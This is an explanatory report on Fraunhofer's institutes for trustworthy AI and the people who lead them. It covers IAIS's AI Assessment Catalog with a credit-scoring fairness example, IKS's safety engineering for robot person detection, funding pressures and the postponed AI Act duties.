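# Fraunhofer institutes working on AI safety, assurance and explainability, and who leads them

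## How Fraunhofer is organised and who leads its work on trustworthy AI

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is a German non-profit organisation for applied research, founded in 1949 and based in Munich. In April 2026 it had more than 30,000 employees at 74 institutes and research units, and a yearly budget of €3.6 billion, according to Fraunhofer (2026). Some older pages list 75 or 76 institutes and nearly 32,000 staff.

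Four of the institutes work on trustworthy AI, the usual term for AI that meets stated requirements such as reliability, fairness, transparency, security, data protection and human control. The Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), in Sankt Augustin near Bonn, develops methods for assessing and certifying AI systems. The Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), in Garching near Munich, engineers them for safety. The Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC), also in Garching, protects them against attack. The Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), in Berlin, works on explaining their decisions.

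### Institutes, directors and money

Fraunhofer's institutes are semi-independent. Each has one or two directors, who set the direction of its research and have to find most of the money for it. Directors usually hold a university chair as well. Raoul Klingner, for example, took up a professorship at TU Braunschweig when he became permanent head of the institute for wood research in May 2026 (Fraunhofer WKI, 2026). Both directors of AISEC hold chairs at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and research groups under those chairs work closely with the institute. New institutes can start inside existing ones. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, Claudia Eckert founded it in 2009 as a project group inside another Fraunhofer institute; it became a research institution in 2011 and an independent institute in December 2013, and now has around 260 employees.

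The funding model explains a good deal about what these institutes produce. Contract research made up €3.2 billion of the 2025 budget. Fraunhofer's *Finances* lists three sources for this money: companies (through contracts and licence fees), public project grants that institutes compete for, and base funding. The federal and state governments pay the base funding in a ratio of 90 to 10, and it covers no more than about a third of the total. Revenue from companies rose 11 percent to €966 million in 2025, while revenue from public projects fell to €1,254 million. External revenue came to 71.1 percent of the operating budget for contract research: 31.0 points from industry, 30.1 from German federal and state projects, and the rest from the EU and other sources. Fraunhofer counts this external share among its criteria for an institute's success, and says the pressure to win contracts is intended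 to make researchers think like entrepreneurs.

Industrial funding shapes Fraunhofer's research on AI. A machine builder will pay for a test of whether its inspection camera misses a certain kind of defect, or for a guideline that its auditors can work through. It is much less likely to pay for an open-ended study of how AI systems far more capable than today's might behave. Manufacturers account for 48.0 percent of Fraunhofer's industrial revenue, so their problems carry a lot of weight. Hanselka, the organisation's president, wrote in the 2025 annual report that Fraunhofer's research "is driven by industry needs".

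Base funding and public grants limit this pull. Base funding supports research whose use lies five to ten years off, and public grants pay for work that no single company would buy. IAIS's project on AI certification, with the Federal Office for Information Security and the standards body DIN as partners, is a flagship project of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia's AI initiative. But under this model an institute may also earn money from the companies whose systems it examines, which is a reason for caution when it reports that its own pilot projects went well.

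### Who leads what in December 2026

In the table, "since" marks a start date. "By" means the person held the post at that time and may have started much earlier.

| Person | Post | In post |
|---|---|---|
| Holger Hanselka | President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft and chair of its executive board | since 15 August 2023 |
| Stefan Wrobel | Director of IAIS | by 2026; accepted the call to Bonn and Sankt Augustin in 2002 |
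| Mario Trapp | Director of IKS | by October 2026 |
| Georg Sigl | Managing director of AISEC | since October 2026; a director since 2010 |
| Franziska Boenisch | Director of AISEC | since 1 October 2026 |
| Thomas Wiegand | Director of HHI | sole director since early 2026 |
| Wojciech Samek | Joint head of HHI's AI department | by 2026 |
| Sonja Holl-Supra | Managing director of the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance | by 2025 |

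Hanselka is a mechanical engineer and, according to Fraunhofer's *Holger Hanselka, President and Chairman of the Executive Board*, its eleventh president. He led the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for the ten years before becoming president. Wrobel was previously a professor of computer science in Magdeburg. A biography distributed by idw, a German science news service, also lists him as co-director of the Lamarr Institute, one of Germany's national centres for AI research.

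The AISEC entries are the newest. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Press Releases*, Boenisch joined Sigl in leading the institute on 1 October 2026, so any page that still calls Eckert the director is out of date.

Samek is the public face of HHI's research on explaining AI, but he is not the institute's director. He is a professor at TU Berlin, and the biography on Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek* describes him as "jointly heading" the AI department, although the line under his name reads "Head of AI Department". The institute had two directors until 2026. In February of that year, it held a farewell for Martin Schell, its long-standing co-director, and Wiegand presented plans for an institute that he would now run alone, with video and AI as one of three core areas (Fraunhofer HHI's *Digital sovereignty, secure AI, strong capital city research*, 2026).

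### The Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance

Fraunhofer has 74 institutes that each look for their own customers, so a company that wants help with AI may not know which one to contact. The Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance, which dates from 2014, addresses this by giving companies a common contact point for its more than 30 member institutes. It also offers strategy advice, development work and training, and advises policymakers on the social side of AI. Wrobel leads the alliance with the title of spokesperson (*Sprecher*), not chair, according to Fraunhofer Big Data AI Alliance's *About us*.

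The Alliance describes its work as services, networking and advice, and mentions no power over a member institute's research programme, budget or appointments. The institutes and Fraunhofer's central bodies control those. A common Fraunhofer position on AI safety would therefore have to come from the executive board or from agreement among directors. Wrobel can speak for the Alliance, but that role gives him no say over what Trapp's or Boenisch's researchers do.

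The members contribute quite different kinds of work. The Fraunhofer Big Data AI Alliance's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* include the AI Assessment Catalog, the IAIS guideline for turning general trustworthiness requirements into criteria for one application. They also include an "uncertainty wrapper" from IESE, another Fraunhofer institute. This software surrounds an AI component, takes the same inputs, adds information about the context, and attaches a confidence value to each output. If a car's camera classifies a road sign in heavy rain, the wrapper can mark that classification as doubtful, and the rest of the car's software can then act more cautiously. A third use case is DigiWeld, a system from IPA, the institute for manufacturing engineering, that detects welding errors from current, voltage and wire feed. Each factory trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters,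 so the production data never leaves the plant.

Holl-Supra manages the Alliance and often presents it to companies. She is a computer scientist who did her doctorate at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. According to 1E9's *Sonja Holl-Supra*, she coordinated a research field of the Helmholtz Association, another large German research organisation, for more than seven years, and later ran a smart-city project before joining. Her talks at the 1E9 festival in July 2026 were about getting economic value out of AI. In a 2025 interview, AI, Data and Quantum Summit's *Inside Fraunhofer*, she said the EU AI Act, data privacy and the search for a worthwhile use were among the things that make companies unsure about starting with AI. She recommended assessment frameworks, test standards and training courses, which is roughly what the Alliance offers on the subject.

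### Safety, assurance and the AI Act

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, which confuses people reading German statements on this subject. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's own faults or limits, while security is protection against deliberate attack. For example, a camera system might stop a robot arm when a worker comes too close. If it overlooks a worker in dim light, that is a safety problem. If somebody tampers with the model so that it overlooks anyone in a certain jacket, that is a security problem. IKS works mainly on safety and AISEC mainly on security.

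Showing that such a system is good enough is a separate task from building it. Assurance means producing evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe or trustworthy for a stated use, in this case stopping this robot in this hall. Assessment means examining a system against stated criteria, and either the developer or an outside party can do it. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the system meets a standard. Explainable AI, HHI's field, covers methods that show what a model's output depended on or what its internal parts represent. An explanation can provide evidence for assurance, for example by showing that the camera system reacts to yellow vests and not to people, but an explanation alone does not certify the system.

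EU law also uses the term conformity assessment, which is the check that certain products, including high-risk AI systems, must pass before going on sale. High-risk systems are those whose uses are subject to strict controls under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. National Law Review (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone uses. AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, forms a separate group.

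Chapter III of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks over the system's whole life, control the quality of the data, and keep technical documentation and logs. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it reaches a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirement on explanation is worded more loosely, saying that the organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly. For most of the stand-alone uses, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Independent certification is therefore often an optional purchase for companies, which matters when judging Fraunhofer's interest in making it credible.

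None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reported in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Older guidance that has the duties starting in August 2026 is out of date. The parts of the Act already in force stayed in force, and two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

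The delay gives companies another year or more to prepare, and they may want the institutes' help, but it also gives them less reason to hurry. Until December 2027, a company that has its hiring software assessed does so for its own reasons or its customers'.

### What the central leadership says about AI

Hanselka talks about safety mainly as a condition for making money with AI. At the opening of the new IKS building on 13 October 2026, he said that AI will be an economic success only if people can safely master the opportunities it brings, and he praised the institute for research that gets AI reliably into use. At the same event, Trapp said that trust in AI depends on reliability and safety (both remarks in Fraunhofer IKS, 2026). Hanselka had made a similar argument in March 2025, when he called for AI models based on European values "as a safe alternative for our companies" (Fraunhofer,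 *Harnessing AI to Enhance Competitiveness*, 2025). In these remarks, safety is a selling point for European industry, and the possibility that very capable systems escape human control, which occupies much of the international debate, does not come up.

Axel Müller-Groeling, the executive board member responsible for research infrastructures and digital transformation, outlined a European AI roadmap in a video interview that same spring. The United States had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment programme, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had presented a model that seemed far cheaper to train. According to the summary accompanying Fraunhofer ICT Group's *Can Europe do A.I.?* (2025), Müller-Groeling said that Europe should not despair but has technological and economic hurdles to overcome. The interview covered financing, the skills of European developers, the use of AI in companies'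 core business, and what the group calls "clever regulation".

On 14 October 2025, Fraunhofer welcomed the German government's draft law for applying the AI Act in Germany (Fraunhofer, 2025). It supported making the Federal Network Agency the central supervisor, so that companies would have a single point of contact, and wanted uniform enforcement across the EU. It also wanted public research organisations to have access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out AI systems. It called for technological sovereignty and noticeably more money for AI infrastructure. Müller-Groeling proposed an advisory board, with members from research and business, at the planned national coordination centre for the Act.

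Fraunhofer would gain from the sandbox access, the extra money and probably the advisory board, so this is partly lobbying. But none of the five points is a request for weaker duties on high-risk systems. The complaint is about bureaucracy and authorities that might each interpret the law differently.

The Franco-German AI Industry Executives' Dialogue, which Fraunhofer led with the French research institutions Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom, put more weight on simplification. It began in Berlin on 24 January 2025 with some 50 leaders from industry and research. Dawex, a company that took part, reports in *French German AI Industry Executives Dialogue Call for Action* that the leaders' first priority was simpler, business-friendly rules, particularly in applying the AI Act and the Data Act. More than a hundred participants then worked on seven areas in workshops. Joachim Köhler, a department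 head at IAIS, contributed to the work on media.

The organisers handed the final report to the two governments in Paris on 17 April 2026. Boris Otto presented it for Fraunhofer. He directs the institute for software and systems engineering (ISST) and chairs the Fraunhofer ICT Group, the group of information technology institutes. The report recommends that governments clarify and adapt the rules so that innovation, competitiveness and sovereignty are compatible, especially in how they apply European law on AI and data. It also recommends extending the cybersecurity label for cloud services to data spaces, the shared infrastructures through which companies exchange data (Fraunhofer, *Franco-German AI Executives’ Dialogue*, 2026). The chapter's title in the report by Fraunhofer, Inria and Institut Mines-Télécom (2026) refers to "AI-Enabled EU Digital Infrastructures", which fits this emphasis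 on clouds and data.

Three months after the handover, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and simplified parts of the Act. The Dialogue had argued for changes in this direction since January 2025, but it is unclear whether it influenced the outcome.

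## Assessing and certifying AI systems: Stefan Wrobel and Fraunhofer IAIS

IAIS develops AI for banks, hospitals, carmakers and public authorities, and assesses whether such systems are trustworthy. It has around 350 employees, according to its own July 2026 profile. Its best-known work on assurance is the AI Assessment Catalog, a guideline of about 160 pages published in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023.

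Stefan Wrobel, the institute's director, co-wrote the catalog with nine others. He studied computer science in Bonn and at the Georgia Institute of Technology and earned his doctorate in Dortmund, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Stefan Wrobel*. He also heads the machine learning and AI lab at the University of Bonn. The North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts admitted him in May 2024, the University of Bonn reported.

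His deputy, Dirk Hecker, has also been professor of data analytics at the University of Siegen since May 2025 (Fraunhofer IAIS's *Our research network*). Maximilian Poretschkin, a physicist, leads the assessment work. He worked at the University of Pennsylvania and for the consultancy Bain & Company before he joined IAIS around 2019. In February 2025 the institute announced a sixth department, AI Assurance and Assessments, with him as its head (Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025)).

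### How the catalog works

No single quality threshold suits every AI system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) illustrates this with machine translation. Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI recommends a BLEU score of at least 35 for translations of social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. The score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a machine translation matches a human one.

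The catalog therefore describes how to work out suitable criteria for one application and then argue from evidence that the application meets them. It sets no thresholds of its own. Developers can use it while building a system, and outside assessors when examining one.

An outside assessment begins with a short description of the application, called the "AI profile". In it, the developer states what the application does, its inputs and outputs, how much people supervise it, where it should not be used, and whether it keeps learning in operation. The profile also covers the software around the model, because the assessment is of the whole application. In a bank, for example, the model may only produce a risk score, while ordinary software applies the cut-off that turns the score into a refusal.

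The next step is to rate the protection needed in each of six dimensions as low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could cause.

| Dimension | What the assessor examines | Risk areas besides change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantage to people or groups | Unfair behaviour learned in development |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and the system | Task distribution; informing and empowering users |
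| Transparency | Whether people can understand, reproduce and check results | Users and affected persons; experts; auditability |
| Reliability | Quality of the model's outputs | Normal inputs; disturbed inputs; inputs outside its domain; uncertainty estimates |
| Safety and security | Accidents and attacks | Functional safety; integrity and availability |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | Personal data; business information |

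Every dimension except autonomy and control has a further risk area called "control of dynamics". It covers what can go wrong after the assessment, when the data, the users or the law change, or when the model keeps learning.

A low rating ends the examination of that dimension. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low, because if errors did not matter at all, a program producing random outputs would do the job just as well. For fairness, the catalog's examples of low need include predicting machine failures, which seems right, and recommending personalised advertising, which is debatable. An advertising system can determine who sees a job offer, and with a low rating, it would not be checked for fairness.

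For each remaining dimension, the assessor identifies the risks that apply in each risk area and sets objectives that describe how much risk may acceptably remain. The objectives then become criteria, with numerical target ranges where possible. The developer documents the measures that meet the criteria, sorted by whether they concern the data, the model, the surrounding software or the system's operation. The evidence for each measure can be a written explanation, a test report, a process description or a combination of these. An assessor can rely on the developer's test results or run independent tests, which give more assurance.

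### A worked example: credit scoring

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse consumer loans. Automated lending is one of the catalog's examples of a high need for protection in fairness. The figures that follow are invented.

The bank begins by identifying groups that the model might disadvantage. The catalog's starting list comes from Germany's General Equal Treatment Act and includes ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual identity. Suppose the bank is concerned about gender. It then needs a formal definition of fairness, and the catalog offers 19.

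Statistical parity compares approval rates. The bank calculates

D = |P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)|

and decides that D may be at most 0.05. It then tests the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose data played no part in training. The model approves 620 men and 555 women, so D is 0.065 and the model misses the target.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Suppose that 800 of the men and 700 of the women would do so, and that the model approves 600 of these men and 525 of these women. Both rates are 75 percent, the difference is zero, and the model passes. (In practice this is harder to measure, because a bank rarely finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

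So whether the model passes depends on which definition the bank chose. The catalog requires the bank to justify its choice in writing but does not prescribe a definition.

If the bank stays with statistical parity, it can reweight the training data, change what the model optimises, or adjust the decisions afterwards. Approving 15 more women would lower D to 0.05. But the model rated those 15 as poorer risks, so the bank should expect more defaults among them, which would reduce reliability. The bank also has to make sure that a lower cut-off for women only wouldn't conflict with equal treatment law.

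The catalog's last chapter discusses conflicts like this and also uses creditworthiness as its example. More information about applicants usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to collect less. Experts may be unable to interpret the most accurate model, and Poretschkin and colleagues think a bank may, after careful thought, accept a less accurate model that experts can interpret. Giving staff more ways to intervene improves human control but can also give attackers more ways into the system.

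A system that misses a target can still be judged trustworthy. The assessor records the gap and rates the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. If every risk is negligible, the system is judged trustworthy, and if any risk is unacceptable, it is not. In all other cases, the bank must plausibly show that it could not reduce the risk without harming another dimension, and the expense of a fix is not a sufficient reason.

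The catalog leaves its users to decide which groups to examine, which metric to use, where to set the threshold, which measures are sufficient and how serious the remaining risk is. Two competent assessors could follow it correctly and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The written record would be useful because a third expert could use it to find where they disagreed, but the catalog falls short of a test that gives the same result whoever carries it out.

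### Applications built on foundation models

The catalog predates ChatGPT and was designed for models trained for one task. A foundation model is trained on very large and varied data and can serve many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to applications that use one. Hecker and Poretschkin are among the co-authors.

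Their procedure has six steps, which are easiest to follow with one of their examples, software that sorts job applications and extracts information from them.

1. The developer defines the task and the inputs that the software must handle.
2. The developer analyses the risks and chooses metrics. Here the software must treat applicants fairly, keep their data confidential and not invent certificates that an applicant never claimed to have.
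3. Public benchmarks help the developer choose a suitable foundation model.
4. The developer selects data for adapting and testing the software, and checks that the test data resemble the applications it will really receive.
5. The developer builds the software and tests it against the metrics.
6. Monitoring continues in operation, because the model, the inputs and any connected systems can change.

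Mock and colleagues give three reasons for assessing the application and not the model alone. First, the evidence for a general model can never be complete, because the model handles an open-ended number of tasks and nobody can verify that it "can do everything". Second, dimensions conflict, and only a specific use shows which should take priority. Third, the same function carries different risks in different places. For example, a system that recognises people might switch on a porch light or help to run a regional train without a driver.

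These are good reasons not to certify a foundation model as trustworthy for every purpose, but weaker reasons to leave the model itself unexamined. A flaw in a widely used model reaches every application built on it, and a small company that adapts the model cannot inspect its training data. Mock and colleagues accept that a review needs both perspectives, but they expect answers about the model itself only if regulation or the market pressures its provider.

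The catalog is also designed for applications with only one AI component. An assessor can examine several components separately, but the method does not cover how they interact, a gap that matters more in 2026 than it did in 2021. Mock and colleagues discuss agents, which call other systems and act on the results, and recommend testing applications with such external connections during operation. These tests help with a single agent, but they are not a method for assessing a team of agents that influence one another.

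### The certification effort

IAIS planned the catalog as a basis for certification from the start. It announced the project with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, at an IT security congress in Bonn on 22 May 2019. They wanted to develop standards that technical testing organisations could later use to judge AI applications (Fraunhofer IAIS, *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung*, 2019). Hecker valued the BSI as a partner because organisations across Germany already recognised and applied its security standards. The group also included Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar in Cologne, and Markus Gabriel, a philosopher in Bonn. They expected to publish the catalog in early 2020 but did not do so until July 2021.

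By then the state's flagship project on AI certification, ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), had begun. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, it started in March 2021 and was due to end in February 2026, but now runs until December 2026. IAIS coordinates the project, and the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it. The partners are the universities of Cologne and Bonn, RWTH Aachen University and DIN. The BSI and about 25 organisations from telecommunications, finance, the chemical industry, trade and other fields are associated partners. DIN and the other partners discuss results with users and test them on practical cases.

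The project's stated products are criteria, methods and test tools rather than certificates, despite its name. DIN's description doesn't mention any company receiving a certificate, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Certificates would be hard to base on the catalog alone because, by design, its requirements are set case by case. DIN lists comparable evaluation among the project's aims, but this would require more agreement on metrics and thresholds than the catalog contains.

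Fraunhofer IAIS stated in February 2025 that the catalog had been taken up in international standardisation, and its 2026 profile mentions work on standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Neither text names a standard that contains material from the catalog. IAIS is more specific about MISSION KI, a federally funded national initiative that it takes part in and describes as building on the catalog. The initiative's partners are developing quality and testing standards and a voluntary AI quality seal based on them (Fraunhofer IAIS's *»AI Act« als Chance* (2024)).

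### Test tools

Filling in the catalog requires evidence, and IAIS has built software to produce it. The institute's 2023 white paper, *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, presents a platform that stores the versions of models, data and tests so that an assessor can repeat an earlier test exactly.

The tool AIBench compares several models over repeated runs and applies statistical tests, so that one lucky run does not determine which model ranks best. Another tool, ScrutinAI, helps experts find out why a model fails. They look through the model's predictions, form a hypothesis (for example, that errors cluster in one type of scan) and examine that part of the data. The institute has used ScrutinAI on a model that analyses medical CT images.

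Testers use semantic testing to find weaknesses that don't show up in average performance. A driving system, for example, may recognise cars well overall but perform badly on cars of one colour. Finding this weakness requires images labelled by colour. Real datasets often lack such labels, so testers frequently generate artificial images.

Fuzzing is more open-ended. The software takes a test input, changes it at random and gives it to the model. It keeps the altered input if the model handles it incorrectly, or if the input activates parts of the network that earlier tests barely activated. The process repeats until the testing budget runs out or a critical error appears.

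IAIS also works on uncertainty estimates. In one of the white paper's illustrations, a driving system detects four objects, two of which are not there. Both false detections have high uncertainty, so the system can filter them out. This single example was chosen to explain the idea and doesn't show how often the filter would fail on the road.

The KI-Absicherung ("AI safeguarding") project also dealt with driving. Carmakers, suppliers, technology companies and research institutes worked on how to prove that AI modules in autonomous vehicles function properly (Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog*). IAIS says it led the project.

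### How strong is the case for the catalog?

In its February 2025 announcement, Fraunhofer IAIS called the catalog a kind of gold standard in Germany and said that numerous companies already used it to assess AI systems. Poretschkin said the institute had examined a large number of applications since publication. The announcement includes no company names or results. In the catalog's foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, the state's former economics minister, describes the first pilot assessments as successful, also without details. All of these claims come from the institute or the government that funded the catalog. They make some use in industry likely, but are little evidence of whether assessed systems fail less often.

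Better evidence could come from two teams assessing the same system independently and then comparing verdicts. An assessor could also publish a system's error rates before and after the changes made in response to an assessment.

Any catalog of risks may lead assessors to focus on the risks it lists. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is incomplete and require the assessor to look for other risks. Fuzzing and ScrutinAI can help, since both can reveal failures that nobody had listed. But fuzzing starts from existing test inputs, and tests can activate every part of a network without covering every situation. For example, tests of a pedestrian detector could activate all its neurons without including a person in a wheelchair.

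The commercial interest that comes with Fraunhofer's funding model is a separate problem. IAIS sells assessments, but it also writes the criteria, helps set standards and advises companies on compliance. In August 2024 it launched a service that breaks the AI Act down into more than 80 controls for a company's development process. It would be awkward if the same people helped a company meet the criteria and then judged whether it had. IAIS gives the catalog away free, so anyone can check the method or offer a competing assessment, and the 2019 plan was for testing organisations to do the assessments. These safeguards help keep the method open to scrutiny, but they don't make a particular IAIS assessment independent, so a customer who needs independence should get the advice and the assessment from different organisations.

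### Views on regulation, European models and advanced AI

In February 2025, Wrobel said companies wanted quality assurance that was technically sound, secure in regulatory terms and economically efficient. He said the new department would cover everything from classical systems to generative AI.

In June 2024 Poretschkin called conformity assessments an important part of the AI Act. He argued that, with so many AI systems in use, these assessments had to become marketable, which would require test tools and automation (Fraunhofer IAIS's *»Scaling AI Assessments«* (2024)). Two months later he welcomed the Act but said that people often lacked experience in applying it to specific cases, as they had when the EU's data protection regulation arrived.

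The institute favours developing language models in Europe. It takes part in the EU project OpenEuroLLM and presents the open Soofi models as a transparent alternative to non-European ones for companies and authorities that want to run AI on their own infrastructure. This adds to the question of independence, because IAIS could assess an application built on a model it helped develop.

In the 2024 white paper, Mock and colleagues, including Hecker and Poretschkin but not Wrobel, address the most extreme risks in a single sentence. They describe upheaval in the world of work and the deliberate spread of misinformation as more concrete than the "risk of extinction from AI". Their method suits that priority because it starts with a defined use and the harm that a failure there could cause. It would be hard to assess a model that pursued its own aims across many uses this way, because the danger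 would not be tied to any one application.

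## Engineering for safety and security: Mario Trapp at IKS and the leaders of AISEC

The AI Assessment Catalog helps people judge an application. Researchers at IKS work mainly on designing machines so that a mistake by an AI component doesn't injure anyone.

Mario Trapp, the director of IKS, came to AI safety from conventional software. In 2005 he completed his doctorate at TU Kaiserslautern and joined IESE, Fraunhofer's software engineering institute, where he headed the embedded systems division from 2009 to 2017. In January 2018 he became acting director of ESK, a Munich institute for connected systems that has since become IKS, and in May 2019 he became its permanent director. He has been a full professor at TUM since June 2022 and sits on the Bavarian government's AI council, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*.

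The institute moved to Garching in May 2026 (Fraunhofer IKS's *Enabling software intelligence. Where reliability drives value*). Fraunhofer IKS reported that guests at the official opening on 13 October saw demonstrations of person detection and AI agents. The institute's methods fit person detection well but are much harder to apply to agents.

### Operating conditions and safety requirements

Factories usually keep people away from robots with fences and light barriers, or run the robots slowly. These measures are safe but reduce productivity. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes an alternative for a hall where workers and driverless transport vehicles move around a fixed robot arm. An AI camera system stops the arm when a person comes near, but lets it continue when a vehicle does.

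Safety standards for factory machinery require AI to meet the same requirements as other software but give little guidance on how. The IKS team therefore borrowed a development process from ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. IKS also contributes to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still in development that could provide this guidance for industry.

Developers need to write down the conditions in which the system has to work, known as the operational design domain. For the robot hall, these include lighting, dust, temperature, the layout, objects that could hide a person, and how people move. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of up to 1.6 metres per second, and 2 metres per second for arms and legs. At that walking speed a person covers 80 centimetres in half a second, so any delay in detection increases the distance at which the arm must react.

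The description also guides which images are collected. Nobody can define exactly what a person looks like to a camera, so the training data effectively become the specification. If no image shows a person kneeling behind a toolbox, the specification doesn't cover that case.

The safety requirements come from a risk assessment of the whole machine. The top requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. Developers divide this into requirements for the mechanical parts, the ordinary software and the AI model. Kurzidem and colleagues think developers cannot derive a definite performance figure for the model at the outset. They recommend starting with an incomplete specification, then repeating data collection, training, evaluation and correction until there is enough evidence for a safety argument.

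This is realistic, but a team that sets its target while looking at its results may settle for whatever the model achieves. The risk assessment offers some protection, because the danger from the arm does not depend on how well the detector performs.

### Weaknesses, uncertainty and the trouble with averages

Engineers can find a model's weaknesses by splitting its task into smaller ones. *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. Besides naming a sign, the model detects whether it is round, has a red border and contains particular digits. Engineers can then count how many of these features distinguish one sign from another. Speed limits of 20 and 120 differ only in the digit 1, so a single error could make the model confuse them. When two signs are this similar, engineers can add another feature or a different kind of detector. In Trapp's example, a learned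 detector and a conventional image-processing program both check for the octagon of a stop sign.

A system also needs some indication of when its model is likely to be wrong. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025), a white paper by IKS and the chipmaker Infineon, applies a similar lifecycle to an AI-based motor control unit. It combines the new AI specification with two established vehicle safety standards. According to Fraunhofer IKS's summary of the paper, software checks for inputs unlike the training data and estimates the uncertainty of the model's outputs while the motor runs.

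In August 2025, Fraunhofer IKS warned that single figures such as accuracy can create "a false sense of safety". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the arm becomes dangerous after three misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in any three consecutive frames is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. But a worker who is crouching in one frame is probably still crouching in the next. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or 8,100 times as high.

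| With a person constantly in view, at 10 frames per second | Independent misses | Each miss makes the next 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 1% | 1% |
| Probability that three given frames are all missed | 0.000001 | 0.0081 |
| Episodes of three or more misses in a row | about one in 28 hours | about 29 per hour |

Both detectors are 99% accurate, so a safety argument based on average accuracy would not distinguish them. The argument must include evidence on how long misses last and in which situations they cluster. Running the same model on more frames doesn't help much if it fails on all of them for the same reason.

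### Monitors and a safe fallback

Engineers can guard against such shared failures with a second detector that works differently. In the PROTECT project, IKS and another Fraunhofer institute, IGCV, combined AI person detection with conventional motion detection. The motion detector should detect people the AI may miss because they are partly hidden or look unusual, for example in protective gear. The arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows when someone enters a middle zone and stops when someone enters the inner zone, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*. Motion detection may miss someone standing still, but this weakness differs from the AI's.

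The institute's project for Hitachi, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025 (Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026)), tested a similar idea on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to carry a cube to a target while a worker entered its space in various ways. Its planner had learned by trial and error, so there was no guarantee of what it would do next. The researchers listed the risks and surrounded the planner with measures that protect, monitor and check it, which they call an AI Safety Envelope.

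The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and measured how often the arm avoided unsafe situations and how often it finished the task. Each protective measure made the arm safer, and the full envelope made it safer than any single measure did. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have stayed safe without it, so the arm finished fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* calls this loss of productivity acceptable.

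The description gives neither rate, which makes the result hard to use. An improvement from 90% to 99% safe scenarios would be substantial but still unacceptable next to a real worker. Even if 10,000 independent scenarios produced no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, and this assumes that the simulated workers behave like real ones. The experiment supports the design principle that different safeguards complement each other, but it doesn't establish that this arm is safe enough for a factory.

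### The safety case, before and after release

A safety case is the written assurance argument for a system. For the robot arm, developers might argue that their operating conditions match the real hall, that the detector rarely misses people under those conditions, and only briefly, that motion detection catches most of the people the detector misses, and that the arm stops in time. Each claim needs its own evidence. Tests of a neural network provide only limited quantitative evidence, so Kurzidem and colleagues also use qualitative arguments, for instance about robustness to sensor noise. The developers then evaluate how confident they can be in the whole argument.

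The argument can become outdated when the factory changes its lighting or buys new vehicles. IKS therefore treats monitoring after release as part of the lifecycle. Trapp also wants developers to work out what evidence the next release will need, so that software in the current release can collect it in "shadow mode", where it processes real data but controls nothing. In his slides, he gives the car industry's cycle time as 10 to 14 days, which leaves little time to rebuild a safety case by hand.

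### Trapp on resilience and regulation

Trapp has argued for years that engineers should make the whole system safe, not only the AI. In *We have to maintain a view of the overall safety concept*, he told Hans-Thomas Hengl that AI will always be more error-prone than conventional software. He proposes a four-level approach: making the AI itself robust and understandable, monitoring it with conventional methods, letting the system adapt to the current risk, and continuing to learn from field data. He added that a system can be safe but useless, like a car parked in a garage.

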